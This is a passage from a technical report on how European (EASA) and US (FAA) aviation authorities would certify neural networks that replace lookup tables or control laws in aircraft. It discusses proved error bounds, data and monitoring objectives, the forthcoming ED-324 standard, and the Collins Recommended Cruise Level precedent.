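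Christensen and colleagues also depart from EASA's guidance by using the whole table for training, validation and testing. The guidance requires that the test set share no points with the training data in safety-related applications. The departure is sensible because separate test data is meant to reveal whether a network has only memorised its examples, and here memorising the table is the aim and no other inputs exist. But EASA would have to agree to it. A network with a proved bound over a continuous range doesn't have this problem, because the developer can run the reference function on as many new inputs as EASA wants.

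Even if EASA accepted the whole mapping, it could still reject the system because of its criticality. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic. If the aircraft's safety assessment classified it that way, the function would be at DAL A, where EASA does not yet accept machine learning.

### What else an applicant must show

A bound covers only a small part of what EASA asks for. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, lists questions for authorities to ask applicants. The table below combines these questions with the 2024 objectives and applies them to the tailplane network.

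| Area | What the applicant must show | For the tailplane network |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | The task, its limits, and uses that are not allowed | It sets the angle for any airspeed, altitude and weight in X |
| Safety | The effect of errors and failures in normal and abnormal conditions | Why an error of 0.1 degrees is acceptable, and what happens if the network stops |
| Reference | The accuracy of whatever the network copies | Where the table's entries came from, and how engineers checked them |
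| Data | Sources, quality, completeness and a separate test set | The table generates the examples, so labelling errors are unlikely |
| Training | The choice of network, the settings, the results and whether the process is repeatable | Records that let another engineer train an equivalent network |
| Explainability | Information that lets engineers, investigators and users understand the outputs | The table's value beside the network's for any recorded input |
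| Human role | Alerts, override, training and responsibility | What the pilot sees and does when the input monitor rejects a reading |
| Monitoring | Checks on inputs, outputs and confidence, with recordings | Range checks in flight, and analysis of the recordings afterwards |
| Security and changes | Protection from tampering, and control of every version | A checksum on the weights, and a new proof after retraining |

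EASA also requires an ethics-based assessment, which should be short for a tailplane.

The data requirements overlap with the coverage argument. To judge whether a data set is complete, EASA suggests dividing the input space into small boxes and counting the data points in each. A developer who has sampled a regular grid already has that evidence. Other kinds of data are much harder to assess. In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried various methods on aviation problems, including ACAS Xu, and found that none was enough by itself and all needed expert interpretation.

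A network with a reference function is easier to explain than most networks. If an investigator asks why the tailplane moved to a certain angle, an engineer can look up the same inputs in the table and show that the network's output is within 0.1 degrees of the table's value. Engineers would still have to explain why the table contains that value, as they would have for the old system.

Some of the monitoring objectives suit a network with a proved error bound less well. EASA wants the system to check that its inputs stay within the expected distribution as well as the permitted range. The distribution matters for a network whose accuracy depends on similar training examples, but a proved bound holds equally for common and rare inputs. An unusual run of inputs could still reveal a failing sensor. EASA also wants an indication of confidence in each output. The developer could offer a fixed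 tolerance of 0.1 degrees, although EASA may have expected a figure that varies from one output to the next.

EASA says an AI-based tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This should help developers who use AI to write code or find proofs, provided a trusted proof checker confirms the result.

### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment (a draft rule for public comment). It responds to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to EASA's outline for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the rules build on the 2024 concept paper, so that paper's objectives on generalisation and verification are likely to influence the binding rules.

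The notice sets out a general framework, and a second notice is needed to apply it to aircraft, air traffic control and other domains. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to publish the second notice in 2026. In September 2026, EASA was still working on the individual domains, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA's conference paper that month lists the first notice among its recent work, but not a second.

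Developers are also waiting for an industry standard, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324 and SAE International as ARP6983. It would do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software, giving European and American authorities a single document both could accept. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the first edition was due in mid-2026. By June 2026 the date had moved to the end of the year, according to ELISA's workshop slides *AI-based Tooling* (2026).

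The first edition will cover only DAL C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a process much like EASA's W. The developer must verify that the trained model meets its requirements and that its performance is maintained on the aircraft's hardware. Their outline of the draft gives formal proof no particular role, so a developer may have to justify using it, as under EASA's guidance.

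EASA's main concern is whether the standard will arrive in time to support the new rules. The FAA objects that the standard concentrates on how developers build a network rather than on the finished network that flies.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's list of objectives. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety recommends using existing processes wherever they work and starting with low-criticality functions. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before installation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. The first approvals will cover only learned AI, which includes every network that copies a table or an MPC law and then stays fixed.

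When an applicant proposes something that existing rules don't address, the FAA and the applicant work out a solution in an issue paper, which records the problem and the agreed means of compliance. The FAA has also told industry what it wants to know about a finished network. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics, and a proved bound would help with most of them:

| Characteristic | Meaning | What a proved ε offers |
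|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | A limit at every input in X, including those not in the data |
| Behaviour | What the network does inside and outside its operating domain | A limit inside X and nothing outside it |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use | An upper limit, usually well above the average |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | No probability, since any doubt is about the proof and the tools |
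| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | A loose limit |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers all valid inputs | No evidence about the data, but certainty that gaps in it cause no error above ε |

The limit on sensitivity follows from applying the bound at two inputs, x and y:

‖N(x) − N(y)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ + 2ε.

If the tailplane table changes by 0.02 degrees when the airspeed rises by one knot, the network's output can change by at most 0.22 degrees, or 11 times as much.

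The FAA's approach suits proofs in one respect, because a bound on the final binary is direct evidence about the finished product. But applicants have no published objective to meet and must persuade the FAA separately in each case.

### The Recommended Cruise Level function

The best-documented agreement so far, and the closest to this report's subject, concerns Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests the best altitude for a flight. The original algorithm needs a lot of computation, so Collins, an avionics manufacturer, replaced it with a small neural network.

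Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, explain that the company and the FAA chose this function as a low-risk trial. The function only makes recommendations, and the pilot always decides whether to follow them, so it fell under DAL D. At that level, Collins and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs with little danger to anyone.

Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper with three kinds of information:

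- **Design and use.** It described the network's structure, its purpose and the conditions in which it would operate.
- **Training.** It explained where the data came from, how the team selected it, and which tools and settings the team used.
- **Performance.** It gave test results to show that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability, along with the criteria for the advisory function.

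The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only part of a larger piece of software.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe tests of the network's accuracy but mention no proof. They do not say whether the tests compared the network with the old algorithm, which would have been the obvious source of correct answers. The algorithm could also have served as the reference function for a proof, but there was little reason to attempt one at DAL D, where tests are enough.

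The case is a useful precedent because an authority has accepted in principle that a network can replace a conventional algorithm in an aircraft. The precedent is limited because an issue paper settles how an applicant may show compliance but does not approve equipment. It also leaves open how the FAA would treat a proof or a learned controller.

In Europe, several manufacturers and suppliers had applied to EASA by 2025. EASA was handling each application individually, using the objectives in its concept paper, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. The concept paper includes worked examples, among them a camera-based landing aid from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. The developers applied part of the guidance in these demonstrations, which are not approvals.

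### The levels where proof matters most

A proof would be most useful at DAL A and B, where testing cannot demonstrate the expected failure rates, but EASA and the first edition of ED-324 exclude those levels.

EASA says it set the limit because it has little experience of the guidance in operation and doesn't yet know what evidence would be good enough for some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. The limit applies equally to a camera network and to a network with three inputs that copies a table. The uncertainty about evidence is a convincing reason for limiting the camera network, which has no reference function, but a weaker one for the table network, because a proof can settle whether it is accurate and generalises.

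A developer also cannot avoid the limit through the design of the wider system, because EASA allows no reduction in level for items inside a learned component.

The exclusion affects some developers more than others. The developer of the tailplane network can keep the table, which has only 8,000 cells. The developer of an MPC law may not be able to keep the solver, because it can take too long on some inputs, as it did for the simulated drone. In that case, the network might be the only version fast enough to fly.

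EASA says it will revisit the limit once it has more experience, but it may be slow to gain experience with proofs, because projects at DAL D have little reason to produce them and projects at DAL A and B cannot start. That leaves DAL C, where a developer could submit a proof alongside a full set of tests, so that EASA could evaluate the proof without relying on it.
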